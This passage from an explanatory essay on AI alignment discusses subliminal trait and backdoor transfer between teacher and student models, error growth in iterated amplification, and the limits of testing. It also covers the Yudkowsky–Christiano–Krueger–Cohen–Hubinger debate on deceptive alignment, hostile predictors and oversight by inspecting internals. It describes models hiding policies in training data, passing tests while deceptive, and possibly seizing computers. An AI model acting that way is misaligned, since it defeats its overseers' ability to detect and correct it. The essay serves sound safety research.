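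The calculation covers one small step. Kitkana and Arora measured a whole training run and found that 78% of the copying steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, about the same as guessing, but the student copied the three extra outputs just as well. So two students with the same starting weights and practically the same loss ended up with very different abilities, because the loss covered only the extra outputs.

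#### How far the effect extends

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is in language models, and Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. Most of the experiments use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

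How often the trait appeared also depended on the prompt. One of the student models named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, when the prompt contained the same introductory instructions as in training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9%, so a developer who tested only without them would have seen little of the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training such as LoRA. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that a trait also passed when all the weights were trained, after a long enough search for good settings. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the same with the small language model Pythia-160M.

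Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need a shared starting point, as Li and colleagues had concluded they do in the digit-reading set-up. Tang and colleagues found that language models don't need one, though it made a large difference when the students learned from sampled numbers. When the teacher and student were built from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points.

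When the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead, pairs from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage. This may be partly because the full probabilities include those for animal names, which directly reveal the teacher's preference. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. It almost vanished between Pythia-160M and a larger student.

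Skills, as well as a taste for animals, can pass this way, at least between models with the same base. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's replies to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue. The teacher answered in French if the question contained a woman's name. After training only on number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and on none with a man's. This suggests that reading through the training data may not be enough to keep hidden policies out of the next model. The transfer was partial, though, and the team had to adjust the training method to get some of their results.

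#### Why an exact match closes this route

All these students learned from teachers whose answers had changed. The teacher that favours an animal chooses slightly different numbers than it otherwise would. Tang and colleagues isolated some of this signal by counting how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then drawing every number in the student's training data at random with those frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family of models.

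Answers produced with the help of a model that exactly matches its tree carry no such signal. Suppose the person consults M(n−1), which matches T(n−1) exactly. Any set of training answers is then just as likely as it would have been if the person had consulted the tree. If the next model starts from random weights, training is also equally likely to produce any particular model in both cases, so M(n−1)'s internals can't affect the result. The next model might still pick up odd traits from the answers, but it would have been just as likely to pick up the same ones from real people.

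This argument holds only if the match is exact and covers whole lists of answers. A model that matches HCH on each question separately could still hide a message in its choice of wordings across answers. If the match is only close, small errors in the answers can carry traces of the teacher, and the experiments with numbers show that a reader may not notice them. An exact match therefore prevents the teacher from influencing a student through the data, but not through inherited weights.

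### Abilities the imitator doesn't need to show

One argument suggests that a very good imitator would have unused abilities to carry into further training. In the exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that to imitate a pocket calculator, you need all of its abilities "in addition to your own". By the same reasoning, an AI system that could pass for human under the strictest testing would have every human ability the test could reveal, plus its own.

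A model that exactly matches HCH may have capabilities that its answers don't reveal. These capabilities make no difference to its answers while it keeps matching HCH. But if further training rewards the model for using them, it will learn to do so far sooner than a model that gives the same answers but starts without them.

Lee and colleagues' bilingual student is a modest real example. After it was trained to copy a model that knew no Korean, 500 steps of further training brought back much of its Korean. A developer who builds an HCH imitator from a model trained on web text would be in a similar position. If the people in the tree can't read Korean and say so, an exact imitator has to say so too, but its weights may still hold most of the ability to read it. The same could be true of hacking skills that Hugh never learned.

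Yudkowsky's argument assumes a system that had other abilities before it began imitating, like a person imitating a calculator, so it doesn't show that every exact imitator has extra abilities. The lookup-table imitator has none, and a network trained from random weights on HCH's answers alone might have few. But the cheapest way to build an imitator is to start from a model that already has many abilities, and imitation training mostly teaches such a model which of them not to display.

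### Whether the original claim survives

A defender of the argument about exact copies can reply that a training step creates a new function. Premise 2, that the model gives HCH's answers, covers only the frozen model and not the one that further training produces. Even when training turns the copy with c = 0 into one that leaves the database open for two hours, the original copy was safe in its answers, and a saved version of it still is.

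This is right, and it limits the worry about amplification. If M(n) exactly matches T(n), its answers are as safe as the tree's, whatever policies its predecessors had. Inherited internals matter because they can prevent the next match from being exact, or because someone may train M(n) further.

The reply makes safety depend on who can change the weights. A company that keeps a frozen model on its own computers can refuse to update it. If it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone with a modest budget can continue the training. Two models that give identical answers on the day of release could behave very differently after further training, and the company could not tell which one is safer to publish by comparing those answers.

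One could strengthen the definition to require that the model still match HCH after any further training. But HCH has no weights, so someone would have to decide how the same training data changes Hugh. The natural choice is to let him read it. A Hugh who learns that maintenance windows should last 31 minutes will change that answer and perhaps ask why, but he won't start leaving the database open. Training a model changes whichever weights lower the loss, so the result would match a person's response to the correction only by luck.

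Developers can apply the same idea in practice by putting the lesson in the question and leaving the weights unchanged. Premise 2 already covers this case, because a question with a page of new instructions in front of it is just a longer question, which the frozen model must answer as HCH would. However, the lesson has to be included with every question it applies to, and Hugh has only a day to take it in, though he can give parts of it to his copies.

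## How much safety is left when the match is only close

Training never matches HCH exactly, so any model developers can build is at best a near-copy. The argument about exact copies carries over to near-copies, but only under a strict definition of closeness.

Take one question and compare the probabilities that the model and the tree give to each possible set of answers. Let δ be the largest difference. The harmful answers are one such set, so if the tree gives a harmful answer with probability h, the model does so with probability at most

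h + δ

An exact copy has δ = 0. If δ is one in a million on every question, asking the model a thousand questions instead of asking HCH adds at most one in a thousand to the chance of a harmful answer. Safety then declines gradually as the match gets worse.

Safety requires δ to be small on every question, but training and testing measure average error over the questions asked. Suppose one model is off by one in a million on every question, and another matches HCH except on one question in a million, where it always tells the user to leave a port open. Both have the same average error, but an attacker who finds one of the second model's bad questions gets the bad answer every time.

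### What testing can establish

Suppose developers draw n questions independently at random, and the model's answer matches the correct target every time. If the true rate of disagreement were r, the chance of this happening would be (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after n questions with no disagreement, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This bound is one in a thousand after three thousand questions and one in a million after three million. No finite number of questions brings it to zero, so testing can't establish exact equivalence.

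Verifying even a one-in-a-million failure rate would take about 8,200 years of work. Nobody has HCH's own answers, so developers would have to compare M(n) with a person consulting M(n−1), which takes a day per question, and they would need three million questions without a failure. Engineers of safety-critical software have the same problem. They have traditionally required a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion missions without a failure, or about 340,000 years even if each lasted only an hour.

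The comparison is even harder if Hugh's answers vary, because one answer can't show whether the probabilities match. Suppose he says yes to a question nine times out of ten. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 answers to the same question, and a real Hugh would remember answering it before.

The 3/n bound also applies only to questions like those the developers sampled. If they sampled last year's user questions, it doesn't cover a question that mentions an event after the model's release, an odd subquestion from deep in the tree, or a question that an attacker designed. For any model that passes a finite test, one can imagine another, such as a deceptively aligned model, that gives the same answers on the test and different answers to everything else.

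Christiano hoped to narrow the gap between the questions people test and the questions the tree asks by having people split each question into pieces too simple to contain an "attack". *Universality and security amplification* uses that word for a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Voting among copies of Hugh doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one copy persuades the others too.

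Developers could then check the simple questions by brute force. Christiano estimated that someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 200,000 a year. He thought testing 100 million random queries on a careful person was feasible, and would be surprised if they contained an attack. If none turned up, the 3/n rule would put the rate of attacks below 3 in 100 million. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 100 million queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and wasn't sure where in between the attacks would start.

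If every question in the tree were simple enough to be common among the tested ones, the tree would no longer ask untested kinds of questions, but it would be less capable. Christiano's example is translation, which goes badly if nobody reads the whole sentence. He wrote that after enough rounds, the system might know no French and have to recommend a dictionary.

### How errors grow up the tree

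Small errors at each level of amplification can add up to large ones at the top. Let ε be the chance of a distillation error, where M(n) answers a question differently from the person consulting M(n−1). Let e(n) be the chance that M(n) answers differently from the true tree T(n), and let k be the number of subquestions the person asks. For simplicity, assume that each question has one answer and that the same error rates apply to the subquestions.

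M(n) can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to copy the person, with probability at most ε. Or the person can receive a wrong sub-answer, and the chance that at least one of the k replies is wrong is at most k·e(n−1). If any wrong sub-answer spoils the final answer, then

e(n) ≤ ε + k·e(n−1)

Starting from e(0) ≤ ε and applying this repeatedly gives

e(n) ≤ ε(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ)

The sum in brackets is the number of people in the tree, so the bound counts one chance of error for each person the models replace. With ten subquestions and an ε of one in a million, the bound is 0.11 at depth 5 and 1.11 at depth 6. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing from depth 6 on.

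The ten-level tree from earlier has depth 9 and 1,111,111,111 people. Keeping its bound below 1% would require an ε of about 9 in a trillion. Verifying that by testing would take about 330 billion clean questions per round, or roughly 900 million years of one person's time. Running the whole tree once would take only 3 million years.

Adding the errors together overstates the total slightly, since two errors can spoil the same answer. If all the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 10.5% at depth 5 and 67% at depth 6, which is still hopeless. The assumption that matters much more is that any wrong sub-answer spoils the answer. Hugh may notice that one reply contradicts the others, or the reply may concern a log file that turns out not to matter. Let s be the chance that a wrong sub-answer changes what he writes. The recursion becomes

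e(n) ≤ ε + s·k·e(n−1)

and the outcome depends on whether s·k is above or below 1. The table shows the bound as errors per million answers, with k = 10 and ε at one in a million.

| Wrong sub-answers that change the result | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,111 | 111,111 | no bound |
| One in five | 15 | 63 | 1,023 |
| One in twenty | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If Hugh lets fewer than one wrong reply in ten affect his answer, the error rate levels off however deep the tree goes. Whether people can do this on hard questions is an empirical matter. It seems plausible for a question about a log file, but less so when the person can't judge the reply at all.

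Voting is another way to stop errors from growing. If Hugh asks each subquestion three times and takes the majority answer, the probability of a wrong reply falls from e to about 3e². With ten subquestions the recursion becomes e(n) ≤ ε + 30·e(n−1)², and the error stays at almost exactly one in a million at every depth.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model working through a long task. Its method, MAKER, samples independent answers at each step until one is k votes ahead of any other. By the paper's analysis, the model can probably complete a million steps without an error for practical values of k, even as its error rate per step approaches one in ten.

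If the model is right nine times out of ten, the standard gambler's ruin formula gives a wrong answer a chance of about 1 in 9ᵏ of taking a lead of k votes before the right one does. If the required lead is nine votes, the chance of error is about 1 in 390 million per step, or 0.3% over a million steps, and each step takes about eleven samples on average. So one bad answer among many need not ruin a long computation, and the simple recursion can be far too pessimistic.

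But MAKER relies on independent samples, and copies of a distilled model may share their errors. Voting also works only if the good answers can be counted as agreeing. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise that the other good answers are also good, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%.

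Distillation may remove some errors by itself. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* describes small experiments on a version of iterated amplification with an unreliable overseer, in which the distilled model learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. This may be because random slips have no pattern for the model to learn, so it picks up only the mistakes the overseer makes consistently. The write-up warns that such small experiments don't yield many insights.

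### Which kind of closeness preserves safety

So far "close" has meant that the answers rarely differ, however they differ. In the exchange MIRI published, Yudkowsky wrote that it was not obvious to him how fast imitation stops preserving alignment as it becomes less exact. He thought it depended on the kind of inexactness, and compared three kinds.

If "near" means that the outputs themselves are similar, he expected the guarantee to disappear "pretty damn fast" when a clever adversary chooses the differences. "Block port 222" is one character away from "block port 22", but it leaves port 22 open.

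Yudkowsky thought the guarantee would be pretty good if the model behaved exactly like Paul Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber", since a slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide a radio transmitter in a Rubik's Cube solver. However, developers would have to know that the model differed from him in no other way.

Yudkowsky thought there was no guarantee left if "close" means that a human judge can't tell the imitator from a person. The imitator could then do any harm that a human can't detect, and he thought this included "an enormous amount of lethal territory".

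Christiano's second case is a model five points duller than he is. It may differ from him on far more questions than a model with a rare hidden flaw, and still be much safer. Its safety depends on what causes its mistakes, which is a fact about its internals, and not really on its distance from him.

Christiano's reply in effect accepted this. His case for alignment depended on the model not doing harmful optimisation, rather than on how closely it resembled a person. He wrote that imperfect imitators would "mess up all over the place", but he hoped to arrange things so that being a lot dumber didn't break alignment. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could get such a model. He thought an AI that could imitate even people of below-average intelligence for a day, well enough to work in huge bureaucracies, would be smart enough to slip things past its overseers.

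#### When the closest imitation is useless

Measures of closeness can also favour the wrong behaviour. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

The person either stacks the blocks in three seconds or, 5% of the time, fails. The developers want a robot that can't work that fast to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does that. A robot that always fails therefore matches the person 5% of the time, while one that always stacks slowly never does. If closeness is measured by how often the robot matches the person, the closest imitation is to fail every time. The usual imitation loss doesn't help either, because it is infinite for any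 robot that can never stack the blocks in three seconds.

Christiano concluded that developers who can't get an exact match lose the assurance that the system "won't do anything I wouldn't do". Its behaviour then depends on how it approximates a goal it can't meet. A distilled model that lacks some of Hugh's abilities is in the same position as the robot. It might answer slowly and correctly, or it might reproduce his mistakes because they are the part of his behaviour it can copy.

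#### How many samples expose a bad predictor

Yudkowsky also estimated how much human data it would take to catch a hostile predictor whose probabilities are close to correct. He imagined a tree of people exchanging a quadrillion messages, where an attacker could corrupt the outcome by faking any one of a billion of them. If the hostile predictor gives a fake message a one-in-a-million probability in each of those billion cases, about a thousand fakes would get through on average.

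The predictor has to take this probability from the messages people really send, so it gives each one 0.999999 times the probability an honest predictor would. Each real message the developers collect is therefore slight evidence against it. After a million messages, the odds against it have grown by a factor of e, about 2.7. Starting from even odds, it takes seven million messages to reach roughly 1,000 to 1.

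If there are a million candidate predictors, some could make lopsided bets and gain a thousandfold advantage by luck, which raises the figure to 14 million messages. Yudkowsky tentatively thought that developers might need that many for each bad predictor. If each message takes a day of human thought, 14 million would take about 38,000 years.

The 3/n rule uses the same arithmetic. If the error rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no errors in three million samples would be e⁻³, or about 1 in 20. Three million clean samples therefore give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million.

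Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, developers could manage with "O(1) samples per bad predictor", a fixed number that doesn't grow as the hostile probabilities shrink. He called this a tricky maths problem, not very scary compared with the others, but didn't give a method. The gap between a handful of samples and 14 million matters less than it seems, because he had also become pessimistic about the scheme that needed them, training a very large set of predictors and discarding the bad ones.

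### Whether training would produce a dangerous near-copy

Yudkowsky's hostile predictor is a worst case. How much it should worry developers depends on whether training tends to produce anything like it. In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that training a model to imitate people might produce something like it even without bad data. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something like that planning. It probably won't learn exactly the right process, and a slightly wrong planning process could be dangerous.

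Krueger's example is a person who looks only a limited distance ahead, or who stops caring about further gains beyond some point. A model imitating that person might learn the planning but miss the limit. Suppose Hugh secures a server by closing ports, and stops when it is safe enough. "Do whatever makes the server safest" is a shorter description than "do what Hugh would do, including stopping when he would", so a model might learn the shorter one instead. That model may recommend closing the same ports as Hugh on small tasks, but on a larger one it might recommend taking control of every computer that could attack the server. Krueger was very uncertain how much this mattered, and granted that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless.

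Cohen and Hutter, in a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, think this argument fails because it confuses two kinds of competence. People pursue goals competently and sensibly, and an imitator's training data show something like this. The frightening kind of competence would involve taking over the world just to be sure of reaching a goal, and they say no human has ever behaved like that. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from such a planner, so the data are evidence against the imitator being one.

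Cohen and Hutter consider the possibility that a few contexts in the data happen to contain only optimal actions. A model would then have to represent people as acting like humans in most contexts and like perfect planners in those few, which they call "curiously cumbersome". They expect an advanced learning algorithm to find any small change that would turn an unlimited planner into a better model of people.

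This reply works well against a model that plans without limits everywhere, since such a model would soon make a bad prediction. It is weaker when the data rarely show the limits. Hugh's answers about single log files give little evidence of where he would stop if he controlled a whole network. In an online exchange, Krueger called a similar objection very good but wasn't sure it was decisive. He imagined a neural network that first learns to plan in general and only later learns the human limits, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

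#### A judge that can see inside

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, answered Krueger by proposing a stronger test than the imitation loss. Developers could train a second system, a judge, to distinguish the imitator's actions from the person's, and train the imitator until the judge can't. If the person accepts correction and the imitator doesn't, the judge should be able to detect the difference in their actions. If the imitator violently took control of an AI laboratory, even a fairly simple judge could distinguish that from what the person would have done.

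For subtler plans, which are harder to spot, Taylor wanted the judge to see the imitator's internal states and to be at least as capable as the imitator. Recognising a harmful plan, and seeing that the person wouldn't carry it out, should then be no harder than inventing it. She also noted that a judge without access to the internals can't tell whether the imitator makes its random choices with a formula or with some feature of the input. Using a feature of the input could make errors coincide, as with the models that all used the same hourly number.

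Krueger didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal judge in time, and was asking about systems that people might build in the coming decades. Yudkowsky raised another problem in the MIRI exchange. The judge must be trustworthy and at least as smart as the system it judges, so developers would already need a trustworthy system that powerful. He soon added that he might see how to make the approach work for exact imitation, though not for imperfect imitation.

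#### Why looking like Bob is not enough

Hubinger argues that a model with a perfect imitation score would be aligned, but he is much less confident about a near-copy. If developers train a model to imitate a person called Bob and know only that it behaves like him, Hubinger thinks the model is clearly unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. This is because it would probably have its own inner goal and just happen to match Bob's behaviour in the cases the developers have seen. He thinks amplifying the real Bob would very likely be safe, but that this doesn't make it safe to amplify the model.

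He therefore wants developers to aim for a model that is actually trying to imitate the tree. Even this can go wrong, because a model that wants to imitate as well as possible might try to acquire more computers. Hubinger thinks a model avoids that danger if its goal concerns only the answers it gives and not the state of the world. He claims that such models exist and are simple enough for training to find, but he acknowledges that most of the work is in steering training to one of them.

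*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what a capable language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that wants power. If developers know only that they trained a model on prediction, Hubinger and colleagues write, "there is nothing we can safely do with it", because it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs. They still consider prediction the easiest objective to get a model to adopt, because it is so simple.

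#### Cohen and Hutter against deceptive alignment

Cohen and Hutter argue that the chance of ending up with the deceptive agent is small. They point out that the examples in the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment involve systems trained by reward, and that conclusions from them should not be applied to imitation without a new argument. They also give two reasons to doubt that deception would arise in an imitator.

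Their first reason is that deception requires beliefs that training does not. To deceive its developers, a part of the network that pursues its own goal must represent itself as running on a computer on Earth, where its outputs will affect the world after training. But such a part would have arisen only because it helped to predict people, and it could do that while treating the world as ending when the current calculation ends. It has never observed its outputs affecting the outside world. A world that lasts longer is therefore an extra assumption, which makes a deceptive agent a less natural result of training.

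The other reason is that deception wastes weights during training. A deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator. During training, the deceptive part only passes on the subimitator's result, which is trivial. Training should therefore replace the deceptive part with something that always approves the imitation, or use its weights to improve the predictions. The deceptive part can't prevent this, because it can only approve the imitation or not, and neither choice is likely to make the update to its many weights exactly zero.

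They address shared weights with the example of a network that names the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, its ability to name artists fades as the weights specialise in pictures. They expect that the ability to decide whether to deceive would fade in the same way, but acknowledge that this isn't a "knockdown argument" and that it depends on the network's design.

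This second reason is strongest while the model is still improving, since large updates change many weights. Near an exact match, the updates are small and average out to roughly zero, so they put little steady pressure on a part that always approves the right answer. Unused abilities can also survive training, as they did in Lee and colleagues' bilingual student, which kept much of its hidden Korean while closely copying a model that knew none. That student had no goal to protect, and its Korean had been useful earlier in training, so it isn't evidence that deception would arise.

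Cohen and Hutter's first reason depends on what the data contain. An imitator of HCH would learn from people who write about computers, servers and possibly the training of AI models. To predict such writing, a model must represent a world that lasts beyond the current calculation. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but they say the inner part has no reason to also model how its own outputs affect that world. Whether it would do so may depend on how readily a network applies general knowledge about AI systems to itself, which neither they nor their opponents measure.

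### Internals as evidence about untested questions

These arguments are all about which near-copy training will find, so someone who could inspect the trained model's internals wouldn't need to settle them first. In the earlier toy model that answers x with a·b·x, a person who sees that the weights multiply to 1 knows the answer to every x. A million tests wouldn't establish as much, because each test covers only the number tried. The internals of a near-copy matter as evidence about its answers, in addition to the reasons they mattered for an exact copy, which were leaks, further training and what the computation might do to simulated people.

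A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this evidence adds to testing. Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that their model is deceptive and will behave well until release. Clean tests leave this at 10%, because a deceptive model would pass them too. The developers then examine the model's internals with a tool that flags 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and it doesn't flag theirs. Out of 1,000 such models, 10 of the 100 deceptive ones and 855 of the 900 honest ones would pass, so the chance that theirs is deceptive falls to about 1.2%. This result depends heavily on the assumed 90% detection rate. If a deceptive model can fool the tool, passing is much weaker evidence of honesty.

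Safety engineers already treat a component's design as a separate kind of evidence. *Reasoning about the Reliability* (2010) analyses systems in which either of two components can bring the system to a safe state. One is ordinary software that presumably has faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that they can plausibly claim it is perfect.

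Suppose a distilled model wrongly advises opening the database port once in 10,000 times, and a short program is meant to block that advice. If the developers are 99% sure that the program has no faults, and its faults are unrelated to the model's errors, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. This kind of program can only protect against harms the developers have thought of.

#### Aiming for acceptable behaviour everywhere

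Christiano asks for less than an exact match on every question. His condition, which Hubinger adopts in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, is that a model should always behave acceptably and do well on average. Such a model can make harmless mistakes about log files, but it must not do anything catastrophic on any input. Testing can't establish this either, because the requirement still covers every possible question.

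One way to get a closer match is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and developers train on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) was an early practical test. It used the safe task of keeping injuries out of generated stories, and gave people a tool for finding failures in a filter that screened the text. Adversarial training can only remove the failures that the search finds. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Then the 25th takes about a year and the 50th about 36 million years, though the deployed model may run into it much sooner.

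For this reason, Christiano also wants informed oversight. The overseer could see into the model's thinking if, for example, the model shared weights with another system that explains its actions. He hopes to get a smarter overseer through amplification, with a person consulting many copies of the current model to check the next one.

Christiano thinks such an overseer might succeed because the harmful behaviour he fears takes skill. A model gets its skill from training, so the part of it that plans a clever betrayal must also be doing something on the training questions. The overseer could then look for that part while the model answers ordinary questions, instead of searching all possible inputs for the one that triggers the betrayal. This would get around the main limit of testing, at least for failures that take skill. He called the whole subject extremely subtle and warned that it was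 easy to go wrong without being more precise.

He imagines aliens who train humans to solve maths problems. If the aliens test only the humans' answers, they may conclude that humans always solve any problem they are given. If they could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance to escape.

The aliens could then try to train this attitude away, but Christiano thought that was risky because many rounds of removing the failures an overseer can see may leave only failures it can't detect. He thought a developer who finds one potentially catastrophic failure and isn't confident in the tools should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.
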